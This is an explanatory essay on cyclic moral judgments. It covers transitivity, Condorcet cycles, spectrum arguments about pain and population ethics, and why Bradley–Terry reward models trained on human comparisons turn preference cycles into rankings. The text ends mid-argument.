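# Cyclic moral judgments and whether a learned preference model should turn them into a ranking

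## Rankings, cycles and models trained on comparisons

A cyclic moral judgment is a set of comparisons that leads back to its start, as when a person judges outcome A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Such judgments interest philosophers because they conflict with the common assumption that outcomes can be ranked from worse to better. They also matter in machine learning, where developers teach AI systems what people want by training them on many of people's choices between two options. The usual method gives each option one number, and numbers can always be ordered, so the model turns every cycle into a ranking. Whether that corrects the people who made the choices or discards something they were right about depends partly on ethics and partly on where the cycle came from.

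Suppose a rescue service can bring about only one of three outcomes. In A, it saves ten thousand people from each losing an arm. In B, it saves one person from death. In C, it saves ten million people from each losing a finger. Someone might judge A better than B, because enough lost arms outweigh one death, and B better than C, because no number of lost fingers outweighs a death. They might also judge C better than A, because losing a finger is perhaps close enough in seriousness to losing an arm for the numbers to matter, and C helps a thousand times as many people. These three judgments form a cycle.

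Judgments that can form a cycle are common in ethics. According to Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, many ethicists would save one life over any number of fingers, yet would save some number of arms over one life. They are therefore drawn to the view that one should minimise total harm only when the harms are close in size. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a principle of this kind, and in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) objects that it requires a cyclic pattern of choice. This debate is about whom one ought to save. A person could accept cyclic duties to save and still deny that the outcomes form a cycle in which each is better than the next. The rescue example compares outcomes, so it involves the further claim that they do form such a cycle. Spectrum arguments, which link two extreme outcomes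 by many small trade-offs, involve that claim directly.

### When options can have numbers

Unless qualified, "better than" means better all things considered, and it applies to outcomes. An outcome can be fairer than another, or better for one person, and still be worse all things considered.

*Transitivity* is the principle that whenever A is better than B, and B in turn is better than C, A must also be better than C. In *Rethinking the Good*, the philosopher Temkin calls it an axiom and argues that spectrum arguments give reason to doubt it. A *cycle* is a chain of comparisons that returns to its start, which violates transitivity. In the rescue example, the first two steps and transitivity imply that A is better than C, but in the third step C is better than A.

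*Completeness* is the principle that for any two options, either one is better or the two are exactly equal in value. Two options violate it if neither is better and they are not equal, and such options are called *incommensurable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a possible example, in which one option makes two more people literate and the other lets two more people reach the age of sixty.

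If the relation "at least as good as" is complete and transitive on a finite set of options, each option can be given a number so that one option's number is higher than another's exactly when it is better, and the same exactly when the two are equally good. If the relation is incomplete or intransitive, no such numbers exist.

Both conditions are necessary. A cycle would require A's number to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which would make A's number greater than itself. Incommensurable options can't be represented by numbers either, because two numbers are equal or one is larger, while two incommensurable options are not equal and neither is better.

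The conditions are also sufficient. To prove this, we can score each option by the number of options in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A is strictly better, its score is higher, because A is included in its own count but not in B's. Completeness ensures that this covers every pair.

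The theorem covers ties as well as strict comparisons, and ties can rule out a numerical ranking even when the strict comparisons contain no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste one grain finds every pair of neighbours equally good, but likes the unsweetened cup better than the cup with 999 grains. If each cup had the same number as its neighbours, the first and last cups would also have the same number, although the drinker prefers the first.

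Such numbers are *ordinal*, meaning that they show only the order. The scores 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking exactly as well as 1, 2 and 300. In a preference model, the gaps between scores also have a meaning.

### One person's cycle, noise and majorities

Researchers use the word "intransitive" for at least three situations, which can look identical in a table of choices.

In the simplest case, one person holds all three judgments and stands by them. The *Preferences* entry gives an example from the philosopher George Schumm, in which an agent chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and she finds the other balls equally attractive. She prefers box 2 to box 3 on the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 on the blue ball alone. She can give these answers every time. But the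 example has a weakness as evidence that values can cycle. She finds the red balls in boxes 2 and 3 equally attractive, and those in boxes 3 and 1 equally attractive, yet prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2. These ties are like the coffee drinker's, and might disappear if she could see finer differences. The moral cases are harder to dismiss this way, because the difference between losing an arm and losing a finger is obvious to everyone.

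Circular answers can also come from a person who has a ranking but sometimes misreports it. Suppose she ranks A above B above C and answers one question in five wrongly, independently each time. Her three answers form a cycle if only the answer on A against C is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, or if only that answer is right, which has probability 3.2%. About one set of three answers in six is therefore circular. A person who changes her mind partway through can also give circular answers, since preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models. Distinguishing such cases from a settled cycle takes repeated questions and a statistical test.

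A majority cycle needs no error and no inconsistency in anyone. Three voters rank three options:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, in a group of three, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. No ranking matches all three majorities, because one that put A above B and B above C would also put A above C. The group has no best option, even though each voter does, because each option loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014), and the pattern is now called a *Condorcet cycle*.

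Cycles can also appear when a company pools the choices of many annotators, the people it pays to compare answers. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated populations divided in every possible proportion among the six rankings of three options, and about 6% of the divisions produced a majority cycle. They also proved that if at least three people draw their rankings at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of options grows. The proof allows some options to be more popular than others, within fixed bounds. Real annotators share standards and don't draw rankings at random, so neither result shows how often cycles occur in real data.

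Another of their results explains why three options get so much attention. When every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three. If the third member of a longer cycle beats the first, the first three members already form a cycle. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

### Training a model on choices

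A *preference model* is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two options people will choose. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for shaping the behaviour of language models. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the standard procedure in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then train a preference model on human choices between pairs of answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model.

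To produce the data for the second stage, an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer explains how air scatters short wavelengths of light, and the other vaguely says it is basically just physics. Some companies ask for more detail, such as a mark on an eight-point scale from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but almost everyone reduces the mark to a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

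Most preference models are *scalar reward models*: they give each answer one number and predict choices from the differences. The standard version is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a person chooses A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Equivalently, $s_A - s_B$ is the *log-odds* of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Equal scores predict an even split. A difference of 1 predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts about 88%. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

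To build such a model, developers usually take an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the whole model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is about 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when she chose B, so surprising choices move the scores most. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on human preference pairs in this way and got the best results from a single pass through the data.

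One score per answer leaves no room for a cycle in the predictions. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, and the model must predict that most people choose A over C. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the size of that majority as well. When it predicts 73% for A over B and 73% for B over C, the differences add up to 2, and it has to predict 88% for A over C. Around any circle the differences cancel:

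$$(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0.$$

Condorcet's three voters do not fit this equation. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, or log-odds of about 0.69, and the three log-odds add up to 2.08. A different formula for turning scores into probabilities would not help. Liu and colleagues required only that the option a majority prefers have the higher score, and proved that, when no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

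The model allows for some circular answers because it predicts probabilities. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a person answers each of the three comparisons independently, about 13% of her sets of answers will be circular, split equally between the two directions. A scalar reward model can therefore account for circles as random error, but it cannot represent a person, or a majority, whose judgments reliably form a circle in the same direction. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the model this way, treating observed choices as a noisy reflection of an underlying strength in each item.

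### What people judge, what is better and what a model should answer

The scores in a Bradley–Terry model summarise choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number. The scores are also an imperfect record of which answers annotators think are better, because annotators work under time pressure and may favour an answer for being long or sounding confident, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes.

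Even if the data were perfect and annotators really did judge the three rescues in a circle, the outcomes themselves might not be better than one another in a circle. Philosophers disagree about whether outcomes can be related in this way, and the *Decision Theory* entry sets out the two main positions. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, in which case at least one of the annotators' judgments must be false. Temkin holds that the considerations that matter most can change from one pair to the next, in which case all three could be true.

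Neither position determines what a model should say to a user. If Broome is right, a preference model that predicted the cycle would represent people's judgments accurately but be a poor guide to value, and someone would still have to work out which of the three judgments to give up. If Temkin is right, a developer who accepted all the annotators' judgments would still have to decide what the model recommends when a user asks about all three rescues at once, because each rescue is worse than one of the others.

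## How a spectrum argument produces a cycle

The rescue example produces a cycle in three large steps. Someone who doubts that any number of lost arms could outweigh a death can reject the first step, which removes the cycle. A spectrum argument covers a similar gap in many small steps, each of which most people readily accept.

The best-known spectrum concerns pain. The philosopher Stuart Rachels devised it, and Temkin developed and defended it. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets it out with 26 outcomes, each of them a possible life:

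| Outcome | Duration of pain | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | excruciating agony |
| B | 2 years | slightly less than in A |
| C | 4 years | slightly less than in B |
| D | 8 years | slightly less than in C |
| … | … | … |
| Y | 16,777,216 years | mild, and slightly less than in X |
| Z | 33,554,432 years | slightly less than in Y, like a hangnail |

The lives are all equally long, and outside the painful period the person is unconscious or in some other state that is neither good nor bad.

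Suppose A is a year of the worst torture imaginable. The agony in B is barely milder and lasts twice as long, so B seems worse than A. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on through 25 neighbouring comparisons to Z, a hangnail that lasts 33.5 million years. Yet many people who compare A and Z directly judge Z better than A, so the judgments form a cycle.

Pleasure produces a cycle in the opposite direction. A year of ecstasy seems worse than two years of slightly milder pleasure, which seems worse than four years of pleasure slightly milder still, and so on. But many people would choose the year of ecstasy over any length of the mildest pleasure, which Rachels describes in *Hedonic Value* (1998) as the pleasure of muzak and potatoes.

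Only intensity and duration should affect these comparisons, so philosophers add conditions to exclude other factors. In Temkin's version, the victim takes a pill that erases all memory of the torture, and the torture does no lasting damage to body or brain. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, gives two conditions for the mild end. The hangnail must not gradually drive the person mad, because Z might then be as bad as torture. The person also must not get used to it, because the extra years would then make little difference and Z would not be clearly worse than Y.

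### From three claims to a contradiction

In Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, the argument rests on three general claims. With one detail made explicit, they are:

1. Any pain is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer.
2. There is a spectrum of distinguishable pains from extreme pain to very mild discomfort, and a finite number of small steps leads from one end to the other.
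3. Very mild discomfort for any length of time is better than extreme pain for a significant time.

The first two claims imply that A is better than B, B better than C, and so on to Y better than Z. The third implies that Z is better than A. These 26 comparisons already form a cycle, without any use of transitivity.

Transitivity makes the cycle contradictory. The first two comparisons imply that A is better than C. Since C is better than D, A is also better than D. Applying transitivity 24 times in this way implies that A is better than Z. But the cycle also includes the judgment that Z is better than A, and two outcomes cannot each be better than the other.

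Transitivity must fail among just three of the chain's outcomes. Suppose we compare A with each of the others in turn. B is worse than A, but Z isn't, so there is a first outcome, N, that is not worse than A. Let M be the outcome just before N. Then A is better than M, M is better than N, and A is not better than N. If N is better than A, these three outcomes form a cycle. If A and N are equal or incommensurable, the three violate transitivity without forming a cycle.

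For this reason Rachels needed only the weaker claim that Z is not worse than A. He strongly preferred Z, but someone who thinks the two ends cannot be compared also violates transitivity if they accept all 25 neighbouring comparisons.

Temkin's estimates suggest that most people accept these judgments. Over many years, he has put two questions to audiences of thousands of people. The first asks them to choose between a pain and a slightly less intense pain that lasts two, three or five times as long. The second asks them to choose between two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that over 95% choose the shorter, more intense pain and over 95% choose the life with more bites and no torture. If so, at least 90% give both answers.

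These are a lecturer's estimates, and the question about the shorter pain doesn't specify an intensity. Temkin sees this as a strength, because people evidently dislike the trade however intense the pain is. But someone who agrees with the general statement has not examined each of the 25 comparisons, and might reject one of them.

The row of coffee cups also led by small steps to a large difference, but the drinker could not taste any single step. Norcross discusses a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man wears a device that delivers electric current and has 1,001 settings. He receives $10,000 each time he moves up a setting and never feels the difference between one setting and the next, yet at the top he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross replies that some of the increases must make the man less comfortable even if he can't detect it, so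 he may be wrong to think that each move leaves him better off. That reply does not apply to the pain spectrum, where each pain is longer but noticeably milder than the last, and people still judge the longer one worse.

### Steps that shrink

Rachels and Temkin originally claimed only that a spectrum of pains exists, and assumed that a finite number of steps would cross it. Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, objected that the existence of a spectrum does not guarantee this, and compared the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Achilles gives the tortoise a head start. Whenever he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on, leaving him another, shorter stretch to run. No finite number of these stretches brings him level with it.

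This could happen with pain. Suppose the worst torture has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail has an intensity of 1. The first step lowers the intensity by 1, the second by a half, the third by a quarter, and so on, while the duration doubles each time. Every outcome could be worse than the one before, but the drops always add up to less than 2, so the intensity stays above 98, far from that of a hangnail.

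A ranking can satisfy all the original claims without a cycle. In one such ranking, any pain with an intensity above 50 is worse than any pain at or below 50, whatever their durations. Among pains above 50, badness is intensity minus 50, multiplied by years. Among milder pains, it is intensity multiplied by years. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it ranks a hangnail of any length as better than torture.

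It also makes every pain better than some slightly milder, longer one. A year at 60 has a badness of 10, while two years at 59 have a badness of 18. A year at 51 has a badness of 1. Two years at 50 would be better, but two years at 50.9 have a badness of 1.8 and are worse. However close the intensity gets to 50, a small enough drop still makes the longer pain worse, but the drops have to keep shrinking and the intensity never reaches 50. The objection is therefore correct that the original claims do not logically imply a cycle.

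Carlson agrees, but regards the flaw as technical. In his diagnosis, the claim about neighbouring pains has two readings. Binmore and Voorhoeve apparently took it to mean that for every pain there is some small drop in intensity that a longer duration can outweigh. It could also mean that there is one size of small drop that a longer duration can outweigh at every point on the scale. The second reading excludes shrinking steps. If torture has intensity $x$, mild discomfort has intensity $y$, and each step lowers the intensity by $\varepsilon$, then about

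$$\frac{x-y}{\varepsilon}$$

steps are enough to get from one to the other. Carlson finds this stronger claim just as plausible as the weaker one.

The ranking with a line at 50 does not satisfy the stronger claim. For any fixed size of drop, some pains just above 50 will fall to 50 or below in one step, and the milder pain will then be better however long it lasts. So anyone who uses such a ranking to avoid the cycle has to accept that, at one point on the scale, a slight relief outweighs any increase in duration. This view about pain is disputable, whereas the original objection was purely logical.

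Carlson's second repair does not need the stronger claim. The steps can shrink forever only if a person can tell infinitely many intensities apart, which surely no one can. If the number of distinguishable levels is finite, a chain that moves to a lower level at each step must eventually reach the lowest.

Later versions state the missing condition. Temkin's 2012 premises refer to "a finite series of steps". In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (2017), Pummer requires every step to be barely perceptible, and no bigger than the difference between a hangnail and no pain. Instead of a fixed doubling, he assumes only that for any number of years at one intensity, some much larger number of years at the next intensity down is worse. He proves that, given transitivity, these premises imply that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

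### The length of the chain

A finite chain can still be very long. If torture has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail an intensity of 1, and each step lowers the intensity by one point and doubles the duration, then 99 steps turn one year into about $6 \times 10^{29}$ years. Larger steps shorten the chain, but each one reduces the intensity more, so people may be less sure that the longer pain is worse.

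Rachels tried both extremes. In one example, the duration grows a hundredfold at each of 25 steps, which makes the neighbouring comparisons very hard to reject, but the chain ends with $10^{50}$ years of pain. The other example fits into a day. It starts with five minutes of an agonising migraine, the duration roughly doubles at each of eight steps, and the last outcome is a day-long headache only slightly worse than being unconscious. Anyone whose headache ends sooner spends the rest of the day unconscious, so they don't return to normal life any earlier.

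Most of the migraine sufferers Rachels talked to preferred the day-long headache, and he considered this the better of his two examples. Its weak point is the size of the steps, because eight reductions have to cover everything from the worst migraine to a headache that is hardly unpleasant. A sufferer might accept twice the duration in exchange for one of these reductions. Rachels thought eight were more than enough.

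Temkin argues by analogy that the chains can be short. Twelve small steps lead from red through orange and yellow to violet. If pain were similar, and the duration doubled at each step, two years of torture would become 8,192 years with a hangnail. Seven steps of two inches lead from a very short man to a very tall one, and seven doublings would turn one year of torture into 128 years of mosquito bites. Norcross objects that red is neither better nor worse than orange, so the colours don't show how much longer a person should be willing to endure a milder pain. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, finds no support for the comparison with height either.

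In a more concrete proposal of Temkin's, which Norcross also discusses, each step lowers the intensity by 20% and doubles the duration. Ten steps lead from two days of torture to 5.6 years of a moderately uncomfortable limp. On Temkin's scale the torture is about nine times as bad as the limp. Norcross once had such a limp while recovering from torn ankle ligaments, and he judged that the fresh injury alone was far more than nine times as bad as the limp. If he is right, it takes many more than ten steps of 20% to get from torture to a limp.

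Another approach is to name the pains and let readers judge each step. Handfield's *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* lists twelve outcomes, starting with a month of excruciating torture, passing through food poisoning, flu, migraine, a sprained ankle and a bee sting, and ending with years of a mosquito bite. These pains differ in kind as well as intensity, which makes neighbours harder to compare. But Handfield notes that if both ends of the list were the same kind of pain, people would be less confident that the short, intense one was worse.

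### One death and many headaches

A spectrum argument can vary the number of people affected instead of the duration, so it does not need immensely long lives. Voorhoeve doubts that a human being could remain the same person over millions of years, but a large number of people can live at the same time.

In one of Temkin's examples, ten people have very serious depression about six days a week. The next outcome seems worse: fifty people are slightly less depressed, five days a week. The numbers keep growing and the depression keeps easing until a huge population feels "pretty down" once a month. Most people would think the last outcome better than the first. If the population grew fivefold at each of seven steps, it would reach only 781,250, about the size of a large city.

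Norcross builds a similar chain from physical harms. He observes that a lesser harm can outweigh a greater one if enough people suffer it. One person spraining an ankle is worse than that person having a mild headache, but not as bad as billions of people having mild headaches. Similarly, enough sprained ankles outweigh a broken ankle, and the chain continues up to some kind of mutilation, enough cases of which outweigh one death. Going back down the chain, one death is better than a large number of mutilations, and so on until the last step, which is an even larger number of mild headaches. By transitivity, one death is better than all those headaches. Many people reject that conclusion, and if they also accept every step, their judgments form a cycle.

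Norcross also gives a version with three outcomes, in which one death seems better than a million people each breaking a leg, the broken legs seem better than ten billion mild headaches, and the headaches seem better than the death. He accepts transitivity and uses the chain to argue that enough headaches really are worse than a death, and that people should revise their judgment to the contrary.

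*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) uses risk as the middle step. One person dying seems better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Their each running this risk also seems better than their each having a moderate headache for 24 hours. Transitivity then implies that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. This version needs no long chain. Each person's risk is small, but five of the five million can be expected to die, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%. Someone who keeps those deaths in mind may no longer think the risks are better than the headaches.

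The many-person argument also has to state its end-to-end claim precisely. Temkin's general principle is that a great enough benefit to relatively few people is better than a small enough benefit to "virtually any number". Voorhoeve points out that these terms are too vague to settle whether saving one life is better than curing a particular number of headaches. The argument would need only the simpler claim that saving one young person's life is better than curing any number of headaches.

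### Adding people to a population

In the third family of cases, the population itself grows. Derek Parfit's *Mere Addition Paradox*, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, compares three populations. Suppose that well-being can be measured on a scale where 0 marks a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding:

| Population | First ten billion people | Another ten billion people | Average |
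|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | none | 100 |
| A+ | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 |

A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off, and ten billion more people with good lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that A+ seems better than A, or at least no worse, because extra lives worth living cannot make an outcome worse. B has as many people as A+, with higher average well-being and no inequality, so it is better than A+ by a principle that Rocché lists as Non-Antiegalitarianism in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*. But many people judge A better than B, since everyone in A has a much better life.

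If A+ is better than A, these judgments form a cycle: A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A. The weaker judgment that A+ is not worse than A doesn't produce a cycle, but it still conflicts with transitivity. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, transitivity implies that A is better than A+, so A+ would be worse than A.

Repeating the two steps leads to what Parfit called the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Each round doubles the population by adding people half as well off, then brings everyone to 80% of the previous top level. After twenty rounds, the population is about ten million billion and everyone's well-being is a little above 1, so their lives are barely worth living. If each round is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, this population is better than the original ten billion people with excellent lives. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance*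 treats Parfit's reasoning as a proof of that conclusion and counts the intuition against it among those most in need of revision.

Each round resembles a step in the pain spectrum, since a small loss of quality accompanies a large gain in numbers. But here the conclusion that twenty billion people at 80 are better than ten billion at 100 is inferred rather than judged directly. It follows by transitivity from the views that adding good lives improves an outcome and that raising the average while removing inequality improves it further. Rejecting the conclusion means rejecting one of those views or transitivity.

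### From Parfit's paradox to three ways out

Carlson traces examples of roughly this form back at least to the economist Roy Harrod, who gave one in 1936 without concluding that betterness is intransitive. Parfit came later but was arguably the first to explore spectrum arguments seriously, according to Pummer. He never used them against transitivity either.

Temkin took that step in *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987), which argues that Parfit's case raises a problem for the notion of "better than" itself. *Is equality essentially comparative?* (Weber 2007) explains that Temkin's argument depended on the view that the same inequality can matter differently in different comparisons. Temkin's article prompted Rachels to look for other counterexamples and, in 1993, to produce the first spectrum argument against transitivity. This argument involves only one person, so it needs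 no view about equality. Temkin published a version of it in 1996, crediting Rachels, whose own version appeared in 1998.

Temkin used to hold that such arguments show betterness to be intransitive. Since his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, he has held only that the claims in these arguments cannot all be true. These include transitivity, the trade-offs between neighbouring options, and the judgment about the two ends of the spectrum. He values each claim and cannot decide which to give up.

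Someone who rejects a neighbouring comparison needs to reject only one of the 25, but must then hold that at some point between agony and a hangnail, doubling a pain's duration does not outweigh a slight reduction in its intensity. If the argument allows any increase in duration, not just doubling, they must hold that at some point no increase is enough to outweigh that reduction.

Giving up the end-to-end comparison means accepting that 33.5 million years with a hangnail are worse than a year of torture. In the other cases, it means accepting that enough headaches are worse than a death, and that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent ones.

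Giving up transitivity allows all 26 judgments about pain to be true. But then people could not safely rule out an option just because another is better.

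## What value must be like for betterness to cycle

All 26 judgments about the pain spectrum can be true only if "better than" can form a cycle. Whether it can form one depends on what makes one outcome better than another, and Temkin contrasts two views. On the *Internal Aspects View*, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, such as how much people suffer in it and how equal they are, so someone could judge its value without knowing the alternatives. On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the considerations that matter in judging an outcome, or the weight they deserve, can change with the outcome it is compared to.

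### Fixed values and shifting considerations

On Temkin's version of the Internal Aspects View, each outcome has a number that represents its overall goodness. The number can come from a complicated formula in which equality, freedom and well-being affect one another's importance, as long as the number stays the same in every comparison. Betterness is then transitive, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

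The values need not be exact. An outcome's goodness might lie somewhere between 1,003 and 1,023 units, for example. Suppose A is better than B when A's whole range lies above B's. If B's whole range also lies above C's, then A's lies above C's, so betterness cannot cycle. Two outcomes with overlapping ranges may be incommensurable.

On the Essentially Comparative View, such numbers need not exist. Temkin thinks most people implicitly rely on this view when they judge the pain spectrum. They compare neighbouring pains by roughly multiplying intensity by duration, which makes the longer pain worse. When they compare torture with a hangnail, they ask how badly each would affect a person's life, and a hangnail has little effect however long it lasts.

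A smaller example, from Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of Transitivity*, has three outcomes in which different people exist. The numbers give each person's well-being, and a dash means that the person never exists:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | – |
| Betty | – | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | – | 20 |

Suppose that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one, and that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Alan is the only person who exists in both A and B, and he is better off in A, so A is better than B. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and she is better off in B, so B is better than C. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and he is better off in C, so C is better than A. The outcomes form a cycle because a different person's well-being decides each comparison.

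The principle behind this cycle develops the philosopher Jan Narveson's idea that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Ranking A above B means giving no weight to Betty's life in B, even though it is twice as good as Alan's in A. Anyone who counts her life in B's favour can reject the first step of the cycle.

Temkin admits that views of this kind are implausible in many cases, but he defends them in others. Suppose ten billion people have a well-being of 1,000 and could help ten billion new people to live on another planet. Under the first plan, trade with the new planet raises the original people to 1,100, and the newcomers live at 800. Under the second plan, the original people fall to 800, and the newcomers live at 1,100 on a more hospitable planet. Many people would judge the first plan better than doing nothing, and doing nothing better than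 the second plan. By transitivity, the first plan would be better than the second. But the two plans seem equally good, since the same newcomers exist under both and their interests count as much as anyone's.

These judgments violate transitivity without forming a cycle. They also depend on giving the newcomers' lives no weight when the newcomers would otherwise never exist. Someone who gives those lives weight in every comparison can avoid the conflict by judging the costly plan better than doing nothing, since it almost doubles total well-being.

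### Whether "better" means having more goodness

Some philosophers think that the meaning of "better" rules out failures of transitivity. According to Huemer, "A is better than B" just means that A has a higher degree of goodness than B, and an outcome's degree of goodness is a property of that outcome alone. Degrees are ordered like numbers, so if A has more goodness than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C. In *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, Bosco (2020) compares "better" to "heavier": A is heavier than B if and only if A's weight is greater than B's.

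Broome holds the more general view that all comparatives are transitive because of what a comparative is. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) support transitivity for all comparatives with evidence from ordinary usage. They borrow an example that uses an invented word, "glof". If we are told that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can conclude that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

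Dorr and colleagues also discuss an apparent exception. With some effort, we could use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul more westerly than Tokyo. They reply that this phrase would not be a genuine comparative, because its meaning would not come from combining "westerly" with the ordinary meaning of "more".

Temkin answers that people can use words as they see fit, so he does not dispute that "better" may have a sense in which it must be transitive. He is interested in another sense, in which calling A better than B means that an impartial judge who considered everything relevant to comparing them would have most reason to favour A. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what reasons there are, which a definition cannot settle.

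The answer limits what the argument from meaning can achieve. Suppose the reasons really did favour outcome A over B, B over C, and C over A. We could stipulate that the word "better" does not apply to these outcomes, but a person who had to choose one would still face the same difficulty.

However, Temkin's answer does not show that reasons ever form a circle, or refute the claim that transitivity is a law of logic. Dorr and colleagues accept that he understands what he is saying and that his position is substantive. They think people can understand a logical principle and still disagree about whether it is true. They do not discuss his counterexamples in detail, but find the evidence for transitivity much more convincing.

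### Why shifting considerations may not be enough

Different considerations can decide different comparisons without producing a cycle. Bosco imagines someone who wants to compare the volumes of objects but knows no formula for volume and has only a balance scale and some jars of water. She compares square-based prisms of equal height by the length of their base edges, objects of the same material by weight, and waterproof objects by how much water they displace. Her method changes from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" remains transitive because every method measures the same quantity. Goodness could work the same way. Betterness can cycle only if the changing considerations themselves make one outcome better than another, and are not just evidence of a fixed amount of goodness in each.

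Handfield (2016), in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that the Essentially Comparative View, even if true, gives little support to cycles. He distinguishes two readings of the view. On the weaker reading, an outcome's own features do not give it a degree of goodness. On the stronger reading, which of two outcomes is better can depend on more than the features of those two, such as which other outcomes are available.

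The weaker reading removes a guarantee of transitivity, but transitivity may still hold. Handfield shows this with an invented word, *fleepish*. One object is more fleepish than another if it is at least two inches taller, and if their heights differ by less than two inches, neither ranks above the other. A 12-inch object is therefore more fleepish than a 10-inch one, but an 11-inch object ranks neither above nor below either of them. Because of such gaps, the objects do not have degrees of fleepishness. The relation is still transitive, because if one object is at least two inches taller than a second, and the second is at least two inches taller than a third, the first is at least four inches taller than the third.

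On the stronger reading, a comparison is incomplete until we say which outcomes are available. Handfield applies this to the cyclic version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, in which population A is judged better than B, B better than A+, and A+ better than A. Each judgment concerns a choice in which only the two populations being compared are available. When all three are available, they could still have an ordinary transitive ranking.

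Temkin needs the stronger principle that conclusions carry over from one choice to another. Someone who found apples better than bananas on Monday, and bananas better than carrots on Tuesday, could then infer on Wednesday that apples are better than carrots. Handfield accepts that the Essentially Comparative View would undermine this inference. But he thinks it is more important that transitivity holds within each choice, because this guarantees that at least one available outcome is not worse than any other.

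He adds that if we compare judgments across choices, transitivity may not be the only principle to fail. Suppose A is the best of the three populations when all are available. Then A is better than A+ in that choice, although A+ is better than A when they are the only two. If B is the best of the three instead, it is better than A in that choice but worse than A when they are the only two. So one outcome could be both better and worse than another, which is even harder to accept than a failure of transitivity.

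Replying to the philosopher Oscar Horta, Temkin (2014) says that his explanation of how transitivity could fail does not challenge other standard claims about how outcomes compare in a single context. That defence works only while the context stays the same, and Handfield's version of transitivity can also hold within a single context.

Temkin could insist instead that we compare each pair on its own, whatever else is available. A, A+ and B would then form a genuine cycle. But which of two outcomes was better would depend only on the features of those two, so the stronger reading would play no part in the cycle. Handfield invents a second word to show that cycles of this kind are possible. One object is more *ertnog* than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it has more mass:

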